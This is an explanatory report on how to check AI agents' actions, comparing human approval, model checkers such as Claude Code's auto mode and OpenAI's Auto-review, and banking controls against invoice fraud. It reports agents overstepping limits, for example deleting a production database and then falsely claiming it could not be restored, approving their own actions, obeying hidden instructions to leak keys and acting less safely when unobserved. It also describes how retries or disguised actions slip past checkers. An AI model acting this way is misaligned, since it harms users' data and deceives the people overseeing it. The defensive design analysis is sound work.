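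A clearer display can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people a new interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The participants found errors faster than with the old interface, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

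Expertise helps too. In the study of hidden defects, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%. The study included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but the pattern is unsurprising. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a company choosing a payment reviewer should look for knowledge of payments rather than familiarity with agents.

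Participants also averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking. But a reviewer with a few seconds per request can't run the kind of test that exposed the missing refunds.

A person adds the most when she knows something the agent doesn't. In the browser game, players disagreed most about a command to read a settings file called ".zshrc". Approving the command would expose the passwords of developers who keep them in that file, but it is harmless for everyone else. Nothing in the command shows whether the file contains passwords.

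Users also know what they want. One unrequested action in Yan's study was buying $12 travel insurance, and a participant who approved it may have been glad to have it. An engineer at PocketOS could have told the agent that nobody wanted a volume deleted, and could have checked what the volume contained before answering the prompt.

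## AI models as second checkers

People approve too many dangerous actions to be an agent's only check, and they can't review every tool call. The agent's own caution is not a reliable alternative. Language models can recognize much of what can go wrong, but an agent may still take an action that it would label dangerous if asked.

### Knowing a risk and acting on it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured this gap in nine models. They ran agents on simulated tools and collected 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky. For example, a user with a nearly full disk might ask for help freeing up space, and the agent might delete files without finding out whether they mattered. The researchers used each run for three tests:

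- **Knowledge:** They described the situation and the action in general terms and asked the model whether the action was risky.
- **Identification:** They showed the model the detailed record of the run and asked the same question.
- **Execution:** They cut the record off before the risky action and let the model continue as the agent.

| Test | Average pass rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
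| Knowledge | 99.3% | 98.5–99.7% |
| Identification | 78.2% | 60.4–88.4% |
| Execution | 13.3% | 4.9–25.6% |

The right answer in the first two tests was always "yes", so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. The execution figure also doesn't mean that agents usually behave dangerously, because the researchers chose situations where an agent had already gone wrong.

The second part of the study is better evidence for a separate check. Tang and colleagues had the same model review each proposed action, using a general description of the run, and tell the agent to try again if it found a risk. The average pass rate on the execution test rose from 14% to 69% across eight models. Just telling the agent to be careful raised it to 45%, so more than half of the improvement was possible without a checker. Still, the result shows that a model can catch risks as a reviewer that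 it ignores as an agent. This is probably because the agent is trying to finish a task, while the reviewer only has to judge one action.

Those models date from 2023 to early 2025. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models noticed a risk and acted on it. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight, and the agent discovers that the computer is running an intensive care monitor. The leading models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases when there was a safe way to do what the user asked, and in 27–40% when there was none. Models that recognized a risk tended to act more safely, but some still went ahead.

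Agents also didn't reliably become more careful when nobody would check their work. Shang and colleagues changed some scenarios so that no one could review the action before it took effect. Of the cases the agent had originally handled safely, 52.3% became unsafe.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic launched auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a checker model, on March 24, 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). By November, it was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026).

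Many actions never reach the checker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and its later documentation describe this order:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can block an action outright or require a person's approval.
2. Actions that only read or search files run without a check. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broader permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because they would let almost anything through.
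3. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because developers can review them later through version control.
4. Everything else goes to the checker, including commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere.

The exemption for file edits saves time but leaves a gap, since an agent can sometimes do the same damage by editing a file as by running a command. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on server administration tasks. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 (36.8%) were edits that skipped the checker, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

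The checker reviews the remaining actions in up to two stages. First it gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. An action that passes this stage runs immediately. If the checker would block the action, it reviews the same information again and reasons through the decision before answering.

The checker has more than twenty default rules about what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unfamiliar code or services, and bypassing safeguards on shared systems. A few narrow exceptions allow routine steps, such as installing software the project already lists as a requirement.

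The checker must also decide whether the user authorized the action. Anthropic tells it to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized. In one incident at the company, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode would block that deletion because the request was vague and the damage irreversible.

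At PocketOS, auto mode might not have stopped the agent from reading the file containing the token, but the delete request would have gone to the checker because it was a command to an outside service.

When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to a person. If it is running without a user interface, it stops instead.

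This limit matters because every retry is another chance for a dangerous action to get through. Suppose a checker misses 17% of dangerous actions, and an agent tries three versions of one such action. If the misses were unrelated, at least one version would get through 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a checker that catches one version will often catch the next.

### What the checker doesn't receive

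Auto mode's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had "implicitly approved" a deletion.

This keeps the agent from priming the checker, but the check isn't fully independent because the checker still starts from the agent's proposed action. A fully independent checker would work out what to do from the user's request, then compare its answer with the agent's proposal.

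Removing tool results from the checker's input protects it from hidden instructions in a web page or document. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a website, the checker never sees it but can still block the agent's request to send them. A separate program scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

Anthropic tested the checker with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on a test set of dangerous actions when it also received the agent's explanations and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

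A checker that can't see tool results loses useful information. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123. The agent may have found that ID by looking up the user's jobs, or it may have guessed. Without the result of the lookup, the checker can't tell. The checker can judge a script the agent wrote, because the contents were in an earlier tool call, but it can't see the contents of a script that was already on the computer.

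By August 2026, Anthropic had restored some of this information. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved code changes, the checker now receives the project's current state. According to Anthropic, it also receives information on whether an upload's destination is public or private. These facts come from the systems themselves rather than from the agent, so they can reveal the agent's mistakes.

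When one agent delegates a task to another, its instructions appear where a user's message would normally be, so everything the second agent does can look authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's original request. It checks again when the second agent returns its work.

### Auto mode's error rates

In March 2026 Anthropic published results from three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help did something dangerous that the user hadn't authorized.

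| | Correct actions stopped | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The miss rate of 17% (9 of 52 actions) is uncertain because the sample is small, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 17% figure may also be too low, because the sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

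Auto mode's second stage reduces false alarms but more than doubles the miss rate for overeager actions, because auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The second stage can therefore let through errors that the first flagged, but it cannot catch any that the first missed. A hospital double check can only reduce missed errors, since either nurse can stop the drug.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a missed dangerous action costs. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. Using both stages instead of only the first would let through about 10 more dangerous actions but avoid about 8,100 false alarms. If a false alarm costs $2, the second stage is worthwhile only if a dangerous action costs less than about $1,600 on average. The average could easily be that low in ordinary programming, but not in work on a live customer database.

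In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the checker's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its side effects.

Ji and colleagues independently tested auto mode on 128 prompts that deliberately left a task's scope or risk unclear, and it missed 81% of dangerous actions, according to Machine Heart.

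Anthropic has since improved the checker. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic made changes, the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Apollo had kept secret, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic published these results in August but did not repeat the March measurements, so the results don't show how far the 17% miss rate has fallen.

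### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar checker for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and blocks internet access. When Codex needs to go outside the sandbox, a separate agent reviews the request. At the time, the reviewer used the model GPT-5.4 Thinking.

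The sandbox greatly reduces the number of checks. In OpenAI's illustration of its internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and run without review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and denies 7. Codex finds a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stops to ask the user after the other 3.

In tests, OpenAI compared the reviewer's decisions on real requests to leave the sandbox with users' own approvals. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests. If all the requests were harmless, its false alarm rate was 0.9%. But people approve many requests out of habit, so some of the denials may have been correct.

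The reviewer also denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. This isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 83% in March, because the two companies used different test cases and Anthropic's came from real sessions. OpenAI's reviewer stopped 99.3% of attacks that used hidden instructions to steal secrets, upload data or run an attacker's code. The figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues write that the reviewer mostly allowed those extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

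Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products, and it made 720 attempts to hijack each agent with hidden instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But this is weak evidence that auto mode is the better checker, because attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without any checker, which left auto mode almost no successful attacks to prevent. The results are more informative about Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with neither the sandbox nor the reviewer. Using both cut that rate by about two thirds. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

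### Magentic-UI's action guard

Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, writes code and handles files, uses simpler rules to decide what needs a check. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an "action guard" for which developers label each kind of action in advance:

- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file. The user has to approve it.
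- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling down a page. It runs immediately.
- **Maybe irreversible**, such as clicking a button. A model decides whether the user needs to approve it.

A model is most useful for the middle group, because the same click can open a menu or buy a plane ticket. The model can let an action run or refer it to the user, but it can't block it. The guard relies on labels and the model's judgment, whereas POLAR searches for a way to undo an action.

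Mozannar and colleagues ran their evaluations with GPT-4o and o4-mini. They tried 24 attacks on Magentic-UI, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions, and none worked under the default settings. When they turned the protections off and used GPT-4o, hidden instructions got the agent to leak private keys and to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions.

The protections therefore mattered, but the test doesn't show how much the action guard contributed, because Magentic-UI also isolates its agents from the user's computer and gives them a browser without the user's passwords. The study gives no miss rate or false alarm rate for the model that judges the middle group.

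In a separate study with 12 users, half thought they shouldn't have to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. That is reasonable, because users can remove the item later. Participants did want to approve payments, emails and subscriptions.

### Safety Sentry's third option

A checker that can only allow or block actions cannot properly handle an action that is acceptable for one user but not for another. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to choose whether to execute an action, ask the user or refuse. The model should ask when an action is legitimate but the user's intention or the target is unclear, and refuse when an action would be unacceptable whatever the user wanted.

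The model assigns a probability to each option and refuses if refusal is the most likely. Otherwise, it calculates

*q* = *P*(execute) / (*P*(execute) + *P*(ask))

and executes the action if *q* is at least as high as a threshold that the operator sets. Suppose the probabilities are 0.50 for executing, 0.30 for asking and 0.20 for refusing. Then *q* is 0.50/0.80, or 0.625. At a threshold of 0.68 the model asks the user, and at 0.38 it executes the action. An operator can therefore make the same model more cautious with passwords than with support tickets. For the services in the study, the thresholds that gave the fewest errors were 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

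Chen and colleagues built their training data mostly from agents' actions on real office software, such as team chat, file-sharing and medical records systems, that was filled with invented data. They then tested Safety Sentry and 18 other models on 1,436 actions. The other models included small ones from Meta, Mistral and Google, five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and larger GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models. The table shows some of the results.

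| Model | Correct decisions | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 8.7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.4% | 6.1% | 47.0% |

Safety Sentry had an advantage because it was trained on thousands of examples labeled the same way as the test, while the other models received only written instructions. Two AI models had proposed the labels, though the researchers checked every one in the test set. The result shows that a small model can learn a particular policy about when to ask, but not that Safety Sentry understands risk better than Claude or GPT.

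A fairer test used an email service that Chen and colleagues had left out of the training data. Safety Sentry's accuracy fell to 85.4%, which was higher than Claude Opus 4.7's 80.8%. Safety Sentry also asked needless questions on 16.5% of the actions it should have executed. For an agent that takes 500 harmless actions a day, that would mean about 82 such questions, compared with about 25 on familiar services. That many questions could bring back approval fatigue.

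Safety Sentry was much better than the other models at taking a user's preferences into account. In one test, the researchers added a note about the user that changed the correct decision. For example, a cautious user might want to confirm every permanent change. With the note, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.5%, while Safety Sentry's fell only from 88.4% to 87.0%.

### Blocking an action without losing the task

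A checker can also help the agent change its plan. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer "proceed", "refuse" or "update". An "update" answer includes an explanation of what is wrong, so the agent can drop the harmful part of its plan and keep the rest.

They tested the system with agents based on Qwen3-32B, Kimi-2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. On average, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 10%, and the share of legitimate tasks completed rose from 28% to 69%. An earlier checker, ToolSafe, often stopped more attacks but also prevented most legitimate work. When Gemini 2.5 Pro faced instructions hidden in tool results, 5% of attacks succeeded with ToolSafe and the agent completed 10% of its tasks, compared with 6% and 81% with the new system.

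The tests contained far more attacks than agents face in ordinary use. But the comparison still shows why a low miss rate isn't enough. If a checker stops an agent from finishing its work, users may turn the checker off.

### The case for model checkers

The most obvious advantages of AI checkers are speed and cost. Safety Sentry took 1.57 seconds to review an action on a single graphics processor, and no person could do that hundreds of times a day. But the agent needed only 3.75 seconds per step, so checking every action would make it about 40% slower. OpenAI avoids most of that delay by reviewing only requests to leave the sandbox.

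Model checkers also don't get tired. In the experiment where auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, its performance didn't decline over a session. But a model checker can make the same mistake every time, so if an attacker finds wording that gets past it, the same wording may work against every customer.

But a developer can also correct such a mistake for every customer at once, which a hospital can't do with its nurses' habits. Anthropic did this after Apollo's tests, and the improvement carried over to previously unseen attacks.

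### The case against them

An AI checker often lacks context that a person would have. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may allow a risky action because it has too little information about the user's systems. Developers can supply more facts, as Anthropic did with the state of a code project, but they have to anticipate which facts will matter.

Ambiguous instructions are harder to deal with, because technical information can't reveal what the user meant. The checker can ask the user, as Safety Sentry does, but this works only if the user reads the question carefully. For the worst actions, a developer can make the checker always refuse, so that it doesn't mistake a vague request for permission. Auto mode now has a category of "hard denies" that it is designed never to approve, including sending code or secrets outside the organization. A user who wants to take one of these actions has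 to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which is somewhat inconvenient.

The third objection is that the checker and the agent may miss the same risks, since language models tend to make the same mistakes. When auto mode launched, its checker ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models users could choose as the agent. The experiment by Tang and colleagues partly answers this objection, because a reviewer based on the same kind of model as the agent still prevented many risky actions. But even with the reviewer, the agents failed the execution test 31% of the time. A second review by the same model, with the same information, would probably miss many of the same risks.

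An agent that deliberately disguises a harmful action as a routine one may get past any of these checkers.

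## Applying the hospital lessons to the design of checks

ISMP advises hospitals to use few double checks, aim them at the most dangerous errors, and keep the second person from hearing the first person's answer. Whether the same advice suits AI agents depends on three premises:

1. Errors are rare, but some of them are severe.
2. Checks are costly, and too many of them make each one worse.
3. Two checkers tend to miss the same errors, unless they use different information.

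### Do the premises hold for agents?

The first premise holds up fairly well. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day takes about eight irreversible actions, few enough for a person to look at each one. But the 0.8% figure doesn't show how many actions were errors. Almost half the calls were for software engineering, and an agent that writes to customers all day would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

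The second premise is true of people but much less true of models. In Sydney, a double check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time. In August 2026, Anthropic decided to stop charging Claude Code users on its individual and team plans for the extra text its checker model processes. The main drawbacks of a model check are delay and false alarms, so a company can have a model check far more actions than a hospital could give to a second nurse.

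The third premise applies to models too. Kim and colleagues used several companies' best models to grade other models' answers. Each judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It gave too little credit to more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A company that uses a weak model to check a strong agent to save money should therefore expect both missed errors and false alarms.

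*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports more dramatic correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. These correlations are less informative than they look, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two sensible forecasters each give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both will be off by 0.7, even though neither made a mistake.

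### Where agents differ from nurses

Agents act far more often than nurses, and people seem to be less involved when the work is harder. In Anthropic's autonomy study, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code nearly doubled in about three months, to more than 45 minutes. An agent may be working while nobody is at the screen, whereas a nurse can usually find a colleague eventually.

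A model checker can be inconsistent even though it doesn't tire. Cursor's *Auto review* describes running the company's checker repeatedly on the same test cases to find verdicts that changed between runs. If a checker allows a dangerous action in six runs out of ten, and each run is independent, an agent that asks three times will get at least one approval 94% of the time. Cursor found that unstable verdicts usually meant its instructions to the checker were too vague, so developers can reduce the problem with clearer instructions.

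Copies of one model also share its faults. If one nurse habitually skips the expiry date, a colleague may still check it. A company that uses the same checker for 50 agents could approve the same wrong action 50 times in an hour, and adding another copy of that checker wouldn't help.

Agents also face deliberate deception. Drug labels can mislead nurses by accident, but an email to an agent may come from a criminal who rewrites it until it works. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that instructions in a phishing email could cause an email-reading agent to download malware. This difference should worry designers most, because the hospital trials planted errors that imitated accidents, and their detection rates don't apply to someone who is trying to get past the check.

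The last difference favors software, because an agent can often test a command on a copy of the data first, while a nurse has no equivalent way to test an injection. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe how an agent on the coding platform Replit erased live records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies in July 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The agent then falsely told the user that the data couldn't be restored. Running the same command on a copy first would have shown that it deleted the records.

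### Safeguards to try before a check

Software allows much more than a hospital ward does, so a designer should first ask whether a check is needed. ISMP ranks physical barriers above double checks because barriers don't depend on anyone's attention, and several equivalent barriers exist for agents.

| Safeguard | Error it removes | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | A huge payment, or a run of smaller ones that adds up to one | Wrong payments below the cap |
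| Narrow permissions | Actions that have nothing to do with the task | Misuse of powers the task requires |
| Trial run on a copy | A command that does more than the agent expected | A command that works as expected but that nobody wanted |
| Delayed deletion | Permanent loss, if someone notices in time | Deletions that nobody notices before the delay ends |
| Saved copy | Loss of the earlier version | Leaks, payments, and harm done before anyone restores the copy |

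A trial run catches an error only if a person or an automated rule checks the result. For example, a rule might stop any command that deletes more than 100 rows in the trial. A company can rely on a saved copy only after it has tested restoring it.

Anthropic describes three actions by its own staff's agents that its checker stopped, and simpler safeguards could probably have stopped all of them. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Blocking uploads to outside sites would have prevented that. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the account. An agent without permission to grant that role couldn't have done so. The third agent tried to shut down software on about two thousand pods, the units the software was running in, and queued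 deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of processors. A limit on how much one command can affect would have stopped it. These safeguards are still useful alongside the checker because it misses some dangerous actions, and an agent can't get past a missing permission by making a persuasive argument.

Banks combine several such limits. *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*, 2021 guidance from the FFIEC, a council of US financial regulators, lists caps on the value and daily number of transactions, and set hours for making them.

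Any delay has to come before a payment is sent. The FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2024), a manual for US bank examiners, describes settlement on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers, as "immediate, final, and irrevocable". A company therefore can't have a 48-hour undo period like Railway's after a wire, and has to hold the payment for 48 hours before sending it.

### Checking a change of bank details

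Some errors get past all five safeguards. Suppose a criminal takes over the mailbox of a packaging supplier that bills $18,000 a month and emails an invoice agent to say the supplier has moved to a new bank. The agent proposes to replace the account number in the supplier's record. It has permission to propose such changes, no money moves yet, and anyone could restore the old number. A trial run would show exactly the change the agent intended, and the sender's address is genuine.

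This kind of fraud, known as business email compromise, cost victims $3 billion in 2025, according to the FBI.

#### What the checker has to find out

The checker should find out whether someone with authority at the supplier asked for the change, and what the new account number is. Comparing the proposed account number with the email isn't enough, because the two will match whether the email is genuine or forged.

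Neither answer can come from the email. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Best Practices for Sending Wire Transfers* (2023) advises staff to verify emailed wire requests by phone, using contact details already on file that they have used before. Wells Fargo's *Understand business email compromise fraud* describes a busy employee who confirmed a change of bank details by calling the number in the email, which the criminal had supplied. His team sent $620,000 the next day.

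Requiring a number that staff have used before protects against criminals who change the contact details first. *How to prevent ACH and bank fraud* (2020), by the same auditor, describes criminals who got into a supplier's email account and asked a government agency to update the supplier's contact details. The agency emailed the known address to confirm, and the criminals replied that the change was correct. They later asked for a change of bank account. The agency followed its procedure and called the number on file, which now belonged to the criminals.

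The auditor recommends a second form of approval for emailed contact changes and a log of such requests. If a supplier's contact details have changed recently, staff should confirm a new bank account in several other ways, such as finding the supplier's phone number on its website. But "recently" is hard to define. The auditor's *Are your ACH internal controls strong enough to protect you from fraudsters?* (2022) warns that criminals may change the contact details months before the bank details. A safer rule is to call a number that predates any emailed change and that the company has used in a conversation it knows was genuine. A change to a supplier's phone number belongs in the same tier as a change to its bank account.

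#### Making the call

The person making the call should receive the supplier's name and the stored phone number. She shouldn't yet see the email, the agent's summary of it or the proposed account number. If she knows the account number, she may ask, "Your new account ends in 7745, is that right?", and a busy clerk at the supplier may say yes without checking. She should instead ask whether the supplier has changed how it wants to be paid and, if so, have the clerk read out the full account number.

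She also has to place the call herself and reach the right person. J.P. Morgan warns that criminals who know about call-backs may phone first, pretending to be the supplier. In another of the bank's scenarios, the supplier's accounts department emails the question to its chief financial officer, but the criminal controls that email account and approves his own request.

Her company's bank may offer another source. Since October 9, 2025, the EU rules summarized in the ECB's *Instant Payments Regulation* have required banks in the euro area to offer payers a check of the payee's name against the account number. A "no match" result is a good reason to stop. A match is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that the supplier asked for the change, and a criminal may have opened an account in a similar name.

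#### Comparing the answers and approving the change

The caller types in the number she heard, and software compares it digit by digit with the number the agent proposed, so she doesn't have to judge whether two long numbers match.

If they match, the approval should cover only this change. In the UT Austin design, software computes a digest of the request, a short code that changes if even one character of the request is altered. The approval contains that digest, the approver's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes later and a single-use number. For the packaging supplier, the request would include the supplier's identity and the old and new account numbers. An agent then couldn't use the approval for another supplier or reuse it next month.

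Just before the change takes effect, the software checks that the facts behind the approval still hold. In this case, the stored account should still be the old one, and the phone number the caller used should still be on file. If either has changed, the approval lapses. After the change, the software reads the supplier's record to confirm what it now contains. It doesn't accept the agent's own report as evidence, because agents can make false reports, as the Replit agent did about the database it had deleted.

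EU payment law already requires something similar. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, a chapter of the rules under the payment services directive, requires the code that authorizes a payment to be specific to the amount and payee, and to become invalid if either changes.

#### Disagreement and silence

If the supplier tells the caller it never requested the change, the company should reject the change, warn the supplier that someone may have taken over its email, and look for other changes requested from the same address. If the supplier gives a different account number, the agent may have misread a digit or the caller may have misheard one. Someone has to find out which, and the corrected request needs a new approval.

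The third possibility is that nobody answers, in which case the stored account stays in place, the new invoice stays unpaid, and the caller tries again. UT Austin's slides warn against treating an unavailable approver as permission. Waiting may annoy an honest supplier or incur a late fee, but paying a criminal $18,000 is much worse. If someone claiming to be from the supplier rings back that afternoon, the caller should hang up and dial the stored number.

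This check still won't catch a dishonest employee at the supplier, or a criminal who has taken over both the supplier's email and its phone line.

### How banks divide the work

Bank examiners look for both dual authorization and call-backs, which prevent different errors. Under dual authorization, one person enters a payment and another approves it. The FDIC tells its examiners to consider whether different people set access rights, originate payments and approve them. They also look at dollar limits for staff, procedures for new payees and whether the bank reconciles its records against independent sources. *Wire Transfer Internal Controls* (2017), from the US credit union regulator NCUA, adds a third role, a reconciler, who compares the records afterwards. A credit union with too few staff can have a board member approve wires.

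Dual authorization makes it harder for one dishonest employee to steal. The Washington auditor describes such thefts, in which employees switch a supplier's account number to their own and sometimes switch it back to avoid detection. But if two honest employees read the same forged email, both may approve the payment. A call-back brings in information that neither of them had. NCUA wants credit unions to use call-backs or two-factor authentication where appropriate, and the FFIEC lists calls to a "pre-established phone number" among the ways to verify someone who wants to reset a password.

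An agent's operator should copy both controls. The agent that proposes a payment shouldn't be able to approve it, raise its own limit or change who the approvers are. This requires separate credentials as well as separate job titles. The FDIC has examiners confirm that nobody who can send wires holds more than one set of credentials. An agent that can approve its own actions, as Magentic-UI did when researchers turned off its protections, in effect holds the credentials of two employees.

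The regulators list these controls as good practice but don't give detection rates for any of them. Long use in banks suggests that the controls are practical, but it doesn't show how much fraud they stop.

### What a tired reviewer adds

A company could skip the phone call and have an employee approve whatever the checker model has already allowed. In Anthropic's experiment, the model blocked 89% of dangerous commands and the testers blocked 13.6%. Together they caught 89.6%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 9.5% of the commands (0.11 × 0.864), and together they would have caught 90.5%.

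Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. The model misses 11 of the 100 dangerous ones. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the model's, she catches one or two of those 11. At ten seconds per prompt, she spends about 278 hours in total, or roughly 185 hours for each additional dangerous action caught. If her misses overlap with the model's as much as they did in the experiment, each additional catch would take closer to 490 hours.

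If the model catches 89% of forged bank-detail requests, it would miss 110 out of 1,000. Adding the tired reviewer would reduce that to 95. Having someone phone the supplier instead would reduce it to 22, if the call exposes 80% of forgeries no matter how convincing the email is.

The model probably catches fewer than 89% of good forgeries, since it reads the same text that fooled the agent. If it catches only 20%, adding the reviewer raises the total to 31%, while adding the call raises it to 84%. The call's 80% catch rate is an assumption, but a much lower rate would still beat another reading of the email. The call is also practical, because a company might make ten a month instead of reviewing 100,000 prompts.

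### Measuring whether a check works

A company can estimate a check's detection rate by planting errors, but it has to test the whole procedure. Cursor runs its test cases through the same system that handles its customers' actions, so the tests reveal both bad judgments and garbled answers that the software can't read. For bank details, a company could arrange a fake request with a cooperative supplier, include a wrong phone number, and see whether the caller uses the stored number. A harder test would change the stored number first.

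The company should also count how often the checker disagrees with the agent, and which of them was right. According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a denial by the checker. Anthropic calls this evidence that the checker is "doing real work", but that depends on whether the denied actions were wrong. A record of 500 calls to suppliers with no disagreements could mean that the agent makes almost no mistakes or that nobody is making the calls. The company can find out which by planting errors or checking the phone system's log. J.P. Morgan describes a company that dismissed its bank's fraud alert because it assumed staff had followed the procedure, when a junior employee had skipped the call.

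The average confirmation time is a poor guide to the delays a check causes. If most changes to suppliers' bank details take an hour to confirm but one in 20 takes two weeks, staff will be most tempted to bypass the check in the slow cases, when a supplier is demanding payment. The company should record the slowest cases and any that staff approved without finishing the check.

The most direct measure is harm that occurs after approval. To compare auto mode with manual approval, Anthropic had a model rate the severity of sessions from 0 to 10. A 0 was a reversible change to local files, a 7 was comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 was irreversible, companywide harm. A second scale rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which is useful because a deletion the user ordered isn't a failure of the check. A company with an invoice agent could rate its losses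 the same way. It should group them by the month of approval, not the month of discovery, because a supplier may take two months to notice a missing payment. Otherwise the most recent checks will always look better than they were.

### Moving an action up or down a tier

A company has to assign tiers before it has much data, so it should expect to revise them. *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, summarizes the Australian and US agencies' advice to start with low-risk tasks and give agents more autonomy only as security controls mature. The following rules would make that advice more specific.

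An action should move up a tier immediately, without waiting for statistics, in any of these cases:

- A wrong action gets past the check and causes serious harm, or would have done so but for luck.
- The company loses a way to undo the action, for example because backups have stopped running.
- Outsiders gain a new way to influence what the agent reads. The FDIC has examiners ask how a bank's risk assessment accounts for new channels for wire instructions, or a substantial rise in volume.
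- The company changes the agent's model, tools or instructions. The old error rate belongs to the old agent, so actions that had moved down should return to their earlier tier until the company has repeated its planted tests.

Moving an action down needs more evidence. If a check finds no errors in *n* actions, the share of actions with errors it can detect is probably below 3/*n*. In the earlier example, a model check on a restorable file edit was worth its cost if more than about 1 edit in 390 was wrong. If the check catches 70% of errors, the company needs about 1,700 checked edits in a row with no errors found (3 × 390 / 0.7) to be reasonably sure that the error rate is lower than that. A busy agent could make that many edits in a week. After moving the action down, the company should keep checking a random sample in case the error rate rises.

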